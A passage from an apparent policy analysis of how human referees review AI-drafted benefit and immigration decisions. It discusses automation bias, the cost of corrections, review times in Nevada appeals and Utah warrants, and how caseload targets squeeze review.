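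In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People's ability to distinguish a target from its surroundings hardly changed, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, which produces more misses but usually fewer false alarms. Professionals were not reliably better protected from this shift than novices. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high.

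Reviewers may also miss errors because their attention lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Both explanations could apply to Haddow. She might notice that the supervisor only said she couldn't remember a conversation, but decide that this isn't enough to question a draft when the drafts are nearly always right. Or her mind might wander and she might not notice it at all.

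Finding a false sentence in a letter differs from finding a knife in an X-ray image because the reviewer has to compare documents, not just look. Officials also get less feedback than many people in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Haddow hears about only a few of her mistakes, months later, so the effect on her may be weaker. On the other hand, staff can learn that errors are rare without such feedback if their agency tells them that drafts are 98% accurate.

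### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested what happens when professionals know how accurate their AI is. He hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematics. The applicants' files came from an international survey that had tested their mathematical ability, so he could score every decision. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from an AI that they knew was right about 75% or about 85% of the time. They had practice rounds with feedback and earned a bonus for accuracy.

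| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although the title suggests that the better AI put them to sleep. The weaker AI slowed recruiters down. The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI had a clearer lead on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were, but that lead was only on the edge of statistical significance.

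The averages in the table also imply how many errors recruiters caught. Each decision was yes or no, so overturning a wrong recommendation always produced the right answer. In every 100 applications, the better AI was wrong about 15 times, and recruiters must have followed it in about 7 of those. The weaker AI was wrong about 25 times, and they must have followed it in only one or two of those. But they also overturned about 23 of the weaker AI's correct recommendations, compared with about 18 of the better AI's. These figures are rough, and the better AI's remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

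Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so their interventions made the results worse. He also doubts that the weaker AI's advantage in accuracy would replicate. The two groups' instructions differed in several phrases as well as the percentage, such as whether the AI had performed "well" or "very well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. He is more optimistic that the difference in time and effort would replicate.

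His argument is strong for recruiters who have to guess mathematical ability from a résumé, but weaker for Haddow, whose file contains a photograph that settles the disputed fact.

### What tests with written drafts add

Clinicians seem to discard the drafts with the most errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. A few subtle errors were more common in the drafts they used. One was failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, but the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it may be due to chance.

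In a more direct test of trust in written drafts, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model, rather than a person, check short business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This shows how overstating the accuracy of drafts can weaken review, though a person's checking might drop less.

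The food-stamp caseworkers, by contrast, could hardly tell good chatbots from bad ones and followed both about equally often. Accuracy probably reduces checking only when reviewers know or believe the drafts are accurate, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. None of these experiments varied the accuracy of full written drafts and counted how many errors officials caught.

### Fewer wrong decisions and weaker review

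Suppose an agency decides 10,000 appeals a year with drafts that are right 90% of the time, and its referees catch 60% of the errors. It then buys a better model whose drafts are right 98% of the time, but referees check them less and catch only 30% of the errors.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors that referees correct | 600 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 400 (4%) | 140 (1.4%) |

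The agency now makes far fewer mistakes, although its review has become much worse. Most claimants are better off. But when a claimant gets a wrong draft, as Pruett did, the chance that the referee will correct it is now 30%, down from 60%.

The table assumes that referees never make a correct draft wrong. With the better model, they correct 60 errors among 10,000 appeals. If they also wrongly changed 1% of the 9,800 correct drafts, they would add 98 errors, and the agency would end up with fewer errors without review.

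So the agency has to measure the accuracy of its decisions separately from the quality of its review. The 98.6% of decisions that are correct could come from the referees in the table, or from slightly better drafts that everyone signs unread. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, treats the rate at which people catch incorrect output as a separate figure, and calls it the most critical one. The difference may also matter legally, since under the 1936 *Morgan* rule a correct outcome doesn't prove that the official considered the evidence.

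### When less checking makes sense

If good drafts need less checking, a falling catch rate may be a sign of efficiency. Lijo makes this precise with a model in which a reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of wrong drafts is above

*k* / (*c* − *r*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* is the cost of missing it and *r* is the cost of fixing it, all in minutes. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The threshold is then about 0.85%.

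Above that threshold, the best policy is to check each draft just long enough to keep wrong decisions at 0.85%, whatever the quality of the drafts. Checking takes about 12 minutes per draft and catches 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, but takes about 4 minutes and catches 58% when 2% are wrong. Even an ideal reviewer's catch rate therefore falls as drafts improve. In this model, better drafts save time but don't reduce the number of wrong decisions until checking stops being worthwhile.

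The result depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does and whose losses the agency counts. If the agency counts only the hour it spends reopening a case, the threshold rises to 10%, and it could justify not checking the older model's drafts at all. That count leaves out the rent Pruett couldn't pay. A wrongly refused asylum claim could lead to someone's death, so a checking time that makes sense for a small overpayment would be far too short for an asylum case.

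An average error rate also hides clusters of errors. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 appeals depend on a photograph, and the better model gets 100 of those 400 wrong. Its drafts are still right 98% of the time, but in the photograph appeals they are wrong one time in four. A referee who gives every draft the same quick look is checking those appeals far too little. The agency could tell her to spend longer on them, but only after somebody has checked enough drafts to notice the pattern.

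A rule change can also make more drafts wrong. Suppose lawmakers amend the good-cause rule, a fifth of appeals depend on the amendment, and the model gets all of those wrong because it still applies the old version. About 22% of drafts are now wrong. If referees still catch only 30% of errors, about 15% of decisions go out wrong, compared with about 9% if they catch 60%. The letters read as well as they did the week before, so referees can't tell from the style that more of them are wrong.

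Lijo also calculates how much evidence an agency needs before it stops checking. It would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong. After the rule changes, it has to start counting again.

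## Why accepting a draft is cheaper than correcting it

A referee who checks every draft still has to decide whether to correct the errors she finds. Signing takes one click, while a correction can take most of an hour, so Haddow might sign a draft despite doubting it.

### What a correction costs

To allow Pruett's appeal, Haddow first has to find the evidence by opening the photograph and noting the date of the text message. Then she corrects the finding by deleting "not" from "The claimant did not raise the schedule change". The refusal depended on that finding, so the letter now contradicts itself. She has to apply the good-cause rule again and decide whether nine days gave the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, which the draft didn't address. After that she writes a new outcome and new reasons.

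Some agencies add a further step to rejecting a recommendation. The Home Office uses IPIC, a tool that follows fixed rules and isn't a language model, to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. Its training materials require caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*. Privacy International, the campaign group behind that finding, complained to the data protection regulator (the ICO) about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The Home Office says in an ICO decision that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either, but even if that is true, rejecting still takes longer. The department does have a sensible reason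 to ask for explanations, since they could reveal faults in the tool.

Suppose the whole correction takes Haddow 45 minutes and signing takes almost no time. She has read the file, but the photograph is too blurred to settle the matter, and she is 60% sure the draft is wrong. She would change it if she went by the evidence alone, but her choice may also depend on how many minutes of her own time she would give up to prevent one wrong decision. Call this number *w*, and assume that wrongly allowing an appeal is as bad as wrongly refusing one. Signing has an expected loss of 0.6*w* minutes. Changing the outcome has an expected loss of 0.4*w* + 45 minutes, because she might be wrong and will certainly have to do the work. She changes it only if *w* is more than 225.

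For any extra cost of *e* minutes, she has to be more than 1/2 + *e*/(2*w*) sure that the draft is wrong. With *e* at 45, this gives:

| Time she would give to prevent a wrong decision | How sure she must be before she changes the draft |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 69% |
| 3 hours 45 minutes | 60% |
| 10 hours | 54% |

A referee can care enough to give up two hours to spare a stranger a wrong decision and still sign a draft she thinks is probably wrong. If she signed 100 such drafts, about 60 decisions would be wrong. If she changed them all, about 40 would be wrong, but the changes would take her 75 hours. That is almost four hours for each wrong decision prevented, more than the two she would give.

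A caseworker has less reason to look for errors when they take longer to correct, because she gains less by finding them. In Lijo's formula, if a missed error is counted as a loss of one hour, the share of drafts that must be wrong for checking to be worthwhile rises from 10% when a fix takes 10 minutes to 33% when it takes 45. If the loss is 10 hours, the same increase in correction time raises that share only from 0.85% to 0.90%. Slow corrections therefore discourage checking most where reviewers, or the agencies that manage them, give little weight to mistakes.

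### Reviewers who had to supply the right answer

In theory, extra work should discourage reviewers from making corrections. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A figure supposedly extracted by an AI system appeared above each table, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

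The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last. Half the workers could win a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

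Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference, but having to type the correct figure did. Workers who had to type it rejected fewer figures, although the extra work was only a few keystrokes. They missed more of the errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who didn't have to type anything. That gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, but there was no sign that typing reduced accuracy.

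This complicates the case against making corrections take more effort. A reviewer who has to supply the right figure must go back to the table for it, and may then find that the AI's figure was right. The trade-off could be even better in an office with good drafts. More than half of the figures in the experiment were wrong, so reviewers had few correct ones to spoil. If nine drafts in ten are right, a fall in wrongful changes protects many more cases. Overall accuracy would improve, but a claimant with a wrong draft would be less likely to have it corrected. Rewriting a decision is also far more work than typing a number, and we can't tell from the experiment how many more errors reviewers would let through to avoid that work.

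Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, including age and sex. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. Those more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough errors to make up for it. Suspicion was a good policy with four figures in seven wrong, but it might do more harm than good where most drafts are right, so the study doesn't show that an agency needs sceptical reviewers. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

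The kind of error also mattered a great deal. Workers caught 82% of the figures with spelling mistakes, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers left it alone. No group did the task without suggestions, so some of the workers' mistakes may reflect how hard the tables were.

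### What translators correct and what they leave

Translators have been editing machine output, which they call post-editing, for much longer than benefits officials have. *Post-editese* (2019) compared post-edited texts with translations written from scratch for five language pairings and found that the edited texts were simpler, more uniform and closer to the structure of the original language. Each sentence may be acceptable, so an editor has no reason to change it, but the finished text still differs from what a translator would have written without the machine.

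Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, looked at outright errors. They had 24 professionals edit machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a negation or swapping two numbers. Six of the translators worked without any highlighting of suspect words, and they corrected 44% of the planted errors. All six removed a phrase that had no counterpart in the original. Three of them restored the missing negation, and only one noticed the swapped numbers. (Highlighting raised the share of planted errors corrected to between 60% and 63%.)

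Other translators then counted the errors in a random sample of the texts before and after editing. These are the average numbers of serious errors for the translators who had no highlights:

| Type of serious error | Machine translation | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, wrong meaning | 21 | 10 |
| Italian, hard to read | 17 | 5 |
| Dutch, wrong meaning | 25 | 18 |
| Dutch, hard to read | 1 | 1 |

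Editing removed about 70% of the serious readability problems in Italian but only about half of the serious mistranslations. The Dutch texts had almost no serious readability problems before editing, and nearly three-quarters of their serious mistranslations remained afterward. These numbers are rough because there were only three translators per language, and they include any new errors the translators introduced. Still, the Italian difference makes sense, because an editor can notice a clumsy sentence just by reading it but has to check the original to find a mistranslation.

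These translators had the original beside the draft, sentence by sentence. Haddow's file doesn't show which transcript line or exhibit corresponds to each sentence of the letter. Current systems translate better than the one in this experiment, so they would leave translators fewer errors to catch.

According to *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), editors made more changes to machine translations than to human ones, perhaps because errors stand out more in unfamiliar phrasing. If so, a reviewer might have caught more errors in an older model's awkward draft than in a junior clerk's. This advantage of machine text would shrink as models come to write more like people.

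### Writers who were free to edit

People writing their own opinions are freer to reject a model's suggestions than translators, who have to follow a source text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

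Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the posts of the fastest writers by 0.38. It shifted the posts of those who took four to six minutes by 0.20, even though they had plenty of time to write five sentences.

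The participants wrote 63% of their sentences with no help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model, so they hadn't simply pasted in its text. Their opinions seem to have moved as well. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few noticed the slant. Even among participants who held the opposite view to the assistant's, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

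In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, while replaying their writing sessions to them. Several said that judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. They would read the suggestion, consider whether they agreed and keep it if they had no objection. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." They felt in control because they knew they could change the text later. Haddow might feel in control of the draft for the same reason, even if she never changes it.

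Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. A model then produced its own version of each paragraph, and the researchers told the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The writers edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, usually very lightly. When they then chose between the two versions, they preferred the model's 63% of the time, even though their own was already finished and choosing it would have taken no extra work. About half of those who preferred the model's version said it expressed their opinion better.

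Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written rated the writers' views as more extreme in the model's versions, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most writers had said they wouldn't want this. The researchers tested three models from 2025, and all had much the same effect. A reviewer may therefore leave a draft alone because she likes it, even where it differs slightly from what she thinks. If Haddow believes that Pruett probably should have waited longer before he quit, she may be content to sign a letter stating that he "clearly failed" to give his employer a chance.

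These studies all concern opinions, which no file could prove wrong, so they are a better guide to how Haddow might come to accept a reading of "substantial" or "reasonable" than to whether she would overlook the text message.

### Edits of style and edits of substance

An agency might count its caseworkers' edits to check whether they are really reviewing drafts. *DivEMT* (2022) describes a standard measure from translation research, which divides the number of words an editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved by the length of the text. This helps estimate how much work the editor did, but it gives every word the same weight, regardless of its effect on the meaning.

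In a benefit decision, an edit of substance changes the outcome, a finding of fact, the rule applied or a reason, while an edit of style changes only how the letter expresses them. Haddow could reword the draft's false finding as "Mr Pruett resigned without first telling his employer that the new hours were a problem." That would replace almost every word, but the finding would be just as false. Deleting "not" from the original sentence would have corrected it. That deletion changes less than 0.2% of a 600-word letter, while making the tone kinder throughout could easily change a quarter of the words and still leave Pruett without his benefit.

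A large share of an editor's changes can be stylistic. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) used a language model to classify edits to machine translations into Sinhala and had native speakers check a sample. In literary texts, 49.5% of the edits were purely stylistic. In a smaller set of news texts examined by hand, most edits fixed punctuation and spelling. Polishing text is part of a translator's job, but an agency that measured review by counting edits would have counted all of these changes as review.

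The count can mislead in the other direction when a model does the editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with revisions of the same essays by three small commercial models. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that tended to push every essay the same way, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

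One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." A grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and turned the student's doubt into a firm claim that America wasn't ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The researchers say that such changes were frequent, but they give examples and no count. Their main measure compares essays using software that places texts with similar meanings close together, and changes in wording can also affect it.

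Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some of them with a model available. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people who had no model. The writers chose how much to use it, so those with no strong opinion may have used it more.

These results matter for Haddow because a model could do most of the work of correcting a draft. She could tell it that Pruett did ask for his day shifts back, and it could rewrite the whole letter in seconds. If a correction took five minutes instead of 45, a referee willing to spend two hours to prevent a wrong decision would need to be only 52% sure that the draft was wrong, down from 69%. But the rewritten letter is a new draft that she would have to check. If she had written that Pruett "probably" sent the message before he resigned, she would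 have to make sure the model hadn't removed "probably".

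## How many minutes a review needs and how many it gets

A referee can't correct an error she hasn't had time to find. The time she needs depends on the file, but a rough minimum is easy to work out.

### The least time a review can take

Suppose a reviewer has a 50-page transcript and a three-page draft decision, with about 250 words on each page. Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 studies cited in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of search warrants. At that speed, the transcript takes about 53 minutes to read and the draft about three.

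The reviewer also has to compare the draft with its sources. The minimum is therefore

*w*/*s* + *f* × *t* + *r* × *u*

where *w* is the number of words to read, *s* is the reading speed, *f* is the number of facts in the draft and *r* is the number of legal rules. Checking a fact takes *t* minutes and checking a rule takes *u*. Suppose the draft contains 12 facts that take a minute each and three rules that take two minutes each, which adds 18 minutes.

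| What the reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reads the draft | 3 |
| Reads the draft and checks each fact and rule | 21 |
| Does all that and skims the transcript at 650 words a minute | 40 |
| Does all that and reads the transcript at ordinary speed | 74 |

Twenty-one minutes may be enough to catch a false statement, but not an omission such as Nadir Selim's answer about the bread. None of these times includes studying exhibits, deciding what counts as "reasonable" or correcting anything.

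Lawyers and judges probably read legal documents faster than most adults, but people understand less as they speed up, even when skimming. The estimate for the transcript seems realistic, since caseworkers in the Home Office pilot took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary.

### Nevada's estimates

In 2024, Nevada's employment department had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals waiting. Officials said that reviewing a hearing and writing the decision took three hours on average, and that a model could issue a ruling within five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state approved the contract with Google for the tool that August.

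In 2025 Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five. But in March 2026 a spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the process took from 10 minutes to several hours.

By the calculation above, three to five minutes is enough to read a three-page draft and check one or two facts. Ten minutes would leave about 28 seconds for each of the 15 checks. Thirty minutes would cover all of them, with nine minutes left for the transcript.

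Stanfield argues that a review can be short because the referees attended the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for". This is a good reason not to read the whole transcript. Fast drafts could make it a better one, because referees have had up to 30 days to issue a decision, and Joan Haddow will remember Colin Pruett's testimony much better on the day of the hearing than three weeks later. But she still has to look at the exhibits and check the law. Stanfield says some hearings last five hours. At 150 words a minute, that is 45,000 words, and few referees could remember all the details.

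The time saved depends heavily on how long the appeal would have taken by hand. The table adds the model's five minutes to the department's lowest and highest figures for review.

| Time by hand | With a 10-minute review | With a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes slower | 25 minutes slower |
| 15 minutes | No change | 20 minutes slower |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes saved | 25 minutes saved |
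| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes saved | 2 hours 25 minutes saved |

For an appeal that takes 10 minutes without the tool, the tool saves time only if the referee reviews the draft in under five minutes, half the department's lowest figure for a review. If she works on something else while the model writes, she saves time only if the review takes her less than 10 minutes. On the department's own figures, the simplest appeals would therefore take longer than before. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent makes a milder claim, that the gain shrinks to almost nothing in simple cases.

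These times also apply only if the referee agrees with the draft. If she doesn't, she has to revise it and the department looks into the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Like the explanations that the Home Office requires for rejected recommendations, this makes disagreeing more work.

A thorough review still saves time in long appeals. If a decision takes three hours by hand, a referee could spend the 74 minutes from the earlier example on review and still save more than an hour and a half. The department could also have referees decide the simplest appeals without drafts.

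The 90% success rate in the contract meant that state workers judged nine rulings in ten to be correct, so the figure depends on how well those workers checked. If they noticed only 60% of the wrong rulings and never objected to a right one, a tool that scored exactly 90% would be right about 83% of the time. The department tested the tool on old appeals, so it could have compared the drafts with the decisions referees had written, though those would contain some mistakes too.

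It is also unclear when the tool came into use. In 2025 Stanfield described it as already working and credited it with making the process four times faster. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation reported in an award entry that year that response times had fallen by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the department was still planning to start using the tool within weeks, after disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. The earlier figures may come from trials. The times in the award entry also run only until a decision is ready for final review, so they exclude the review itself.

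The department has since begun using the tool for appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). It does not appear to have published any results from live use, such as how long referees spend on a draft or how often they change one. Lawmakers plan to consider new oversight of government AI in the session that begins in February 2027. State senator Edgar Flores, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, wants to make sure a human ultimately makes these decisions.

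### How fast Utah judges approve warrants

Utah has much better records of how long officials spend on text that someone else wrote. A police officer there who wants to search a home or a phone fills in an electronic form with an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. A judge decides whether the facts give probable cause for the search, and nobody speaks for the target of the search. The software has already filled in most of the warrant by the time the judge approves it. No language model was involved in the period that de Figueiredo and colleagues studied, but the judges, like Haddow, had a finished text that they could simply approve.

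The software records when a judge opens a request and when the judge decides it. De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed about 33,500 submissions to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved more than 93% of requests on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting requests that officers withdrew.

| Decision | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
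| Approved | 57 seconds | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Denied | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s | 20 min 51 s |
| All, including withdrawn | 57 seconds | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 3 s |

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. A judge who denies a request has to give a reason, so some of the extra time may have been spent writing it. Judges may also have opened each request expecting to approve it and slowed down only when something looked wrong, which is how de Figueiredo and colleagues interpret the difference.

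To find out whether judges read the affidavits in full, the researchers compared the length of each approved affidavit with the time the judge took. They also plotted how long affidavits would take to read at speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit, even at 650 words a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification, so reading all of it in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

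Judges might reasonably skip parts of an affidavit, such as the officer's qualifications, so the researchers used software to isolate the facts. These came to a median of 465 words, about half the length of a typical affidavit, and take just under two minutes to read at ordinary speed. A judge who went straight to the facts could have read them within the typical three-minute review, so that review time isn't strong evidence that judges skipped anything important.

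The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The researchers separately examined 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmitted requests. The median time was 43 seconds and the median length of the facts was 438 words. At those medians, a judge would have to read roughly 600 words a minute, about the speed at which people can scan a page for a particular word, and would have no time to consider whether the facts justify a search.

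Longer affidavits also got hardly any more time than shorter ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a few requests left open for hours can hide a relationship among the rest. Length did have a statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for other factors.

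Easy cases don't explain the short times either. Requests for blood tests in drink-driving cases are short and very similar, but leaving them out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted requests raised it by three seconds. When the researchers removed affidavits that closely resembled others, the median fell slightly.

The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen warrants and found several with very thin grounds for a search. One of the fastest approvals took a judge 39 seconds. That warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but didn't identify the phone's owner or location. The judge had apparently accepted the text that the officer put in the form, though anyone reading the warrant could have noticed the error. The researchers couldn't say how many warrants judges should have refused, or whether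 slower judges made fewer mistakes.

In one district, the slowest judge typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every request, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the system as a whole is not a pure rubber stamp, though they suspect that judges who approve everything may treat review as a formality.

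The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says it told the researchers about flaws in their methods and errors in their data almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary's own data show that judges spend about 12 minutes on average.

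That figure is consistent with a median of three minutes. If nine reviews take three minutes each and the tenth takes 93, the median is three and the mean is 12. The study's mean is about nine minutes without the 17 most extreme records and nearly 23 with them. Earlier state data had the same pattern. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported an average of about eight minutes, although judges had approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three minutes.

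An error in the timing data would be more serious. Some judges told the researchers that the system had logged them out during a review, which might have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this, but acknowledged that their version of the data probably wouldn't show it. But the clock also runs while a judge edits the warrant or answers the phone, so many recorded times are probably too long.

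### Experiments that limit time

The Utah records can't show what the same judges would have done with more time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts working alone estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI system's estimates. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

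| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments changed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

For the third row, a judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. The experts switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, but the wrong judgments they switched to were further from the truth under time pressure. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

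There is better evidence that participants gave the AI's estimates more weight when they had to hurry. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, their final answer was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. A separate measure of how far they moved towards the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

Hurried experts with the AI still made smaller errors on average than unhurried experts without it. An agency with too few staff could reasonably take this as an argument for drafts, although practice may explain some of the improvement because the AI round always came second. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the 38 changed judgments came from ordinary inconsistency.

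Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results. In Rastogi and colleagues' student-performance experiment, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. But time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring in a study of consumers judging prices, and in another experiment people relied less on an automated aid when time was short.

In an earlier study of real courts, De Figueiredo and other researchers found that judges facing a deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes. An unpublished paper on the same deadline also found faster decisions, but its results on mistakes were mixed.

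A shortage of time could do more harm in benefit appeals than it did in the experiment with pathologists, because a pathologist can see the whole image in ten seconds, while a referee who runs out of time may never open the exhibit that would change her mind. None of these experiments gave officials a full case file and a written draft and then varied how long they had.

### What a time log can prove

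Suppose the log shows that Haddow signed Pruett's 600-word letter 40 seconds after opening it. To read it all in that time, she would have had to read 900 words a minute. Unless she had read it elsewhere, she almost certainly didn't read it all carefully. But she may have decided the outcome at the hearing, so a very short review time is better evidence that she didn't check the reasons than that she didn't judge the outcome.

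Some appeals are easy to review. If a claimant missed the deadline by six months and gave no excuse, a referee may need only two minutes to confirm the dates. A judge who has just read one affidavit about a gang of burglars can also move quickly through four more that differ only in the suspect's name. Texas judges who quickly sign orders drafted by one party may already know the case, so their speed alone doesn't show that they reviewed the orders too little.

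Long recorded times are even less reliable than short ones as evidence of how much time a reviewer spent reading. One Utah approval has a recorded time of about 59 days, and the judge almost certainly did not spend all of it reading. A referee who knows that her agency checks the log could leave a letter open while she does something else.

An agency can learn more from review times across many cases than from a single one. It could compare them with draft length and the number of exhibits, separately for appeals where the referee held the hearing and those where she didn't. If a referee spends four minutes on every letter, whether the file has two exhibits or 20, she probably isn't checking the exhibits. The agency should then find out whether she had time to, since an annual case quota may leave her only a few minutes for each draft.

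## Caseload targets in benefits and immigration decisions

A case quota limits how long an official can spend on each case. A full-time official works about 1,750 hours a year after leave and holidays. If an official has to decide 700 appeals in that time, each one gets about two and a half hours, including reading the file, holding the hearing and writing the decision letter.

### What happens to the time a draft saves

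Suppose Haddow spends an hour on the hearing, half an hour reading the file and an hour writing the decision. Her agency then brings in a model to draft the decisions. If the target stays at 700, she has 90 minutes for the file and the draft, which is more than the 74 minutes a full review took in the earlier example. But her managers may notice that referees have an extra hour per case and raise the target.

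| Appeals per year | Minutes per appeal | Minutes left after a one-hour hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 90 |
| 784 | 134 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 45 |
| 1,167 | 90 | 30 |
| 1,400 | 75 | 15 |

With a target of 784, the agency gets 12% more decisions and Haddow still has time for a full review. At 1,167, the higher target uses up all the time saved, so she is back to half an hour and now has to check a draft in that time too. At 1,400, she has less than the 21 minutes it takes to check the draft's facts and rules.

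An agency can also raise caseloads without announcing a new target. If ten referees share 7,000 appeals a year and four leave, each remaining referee's caseload rises from 700 to about 1,167.

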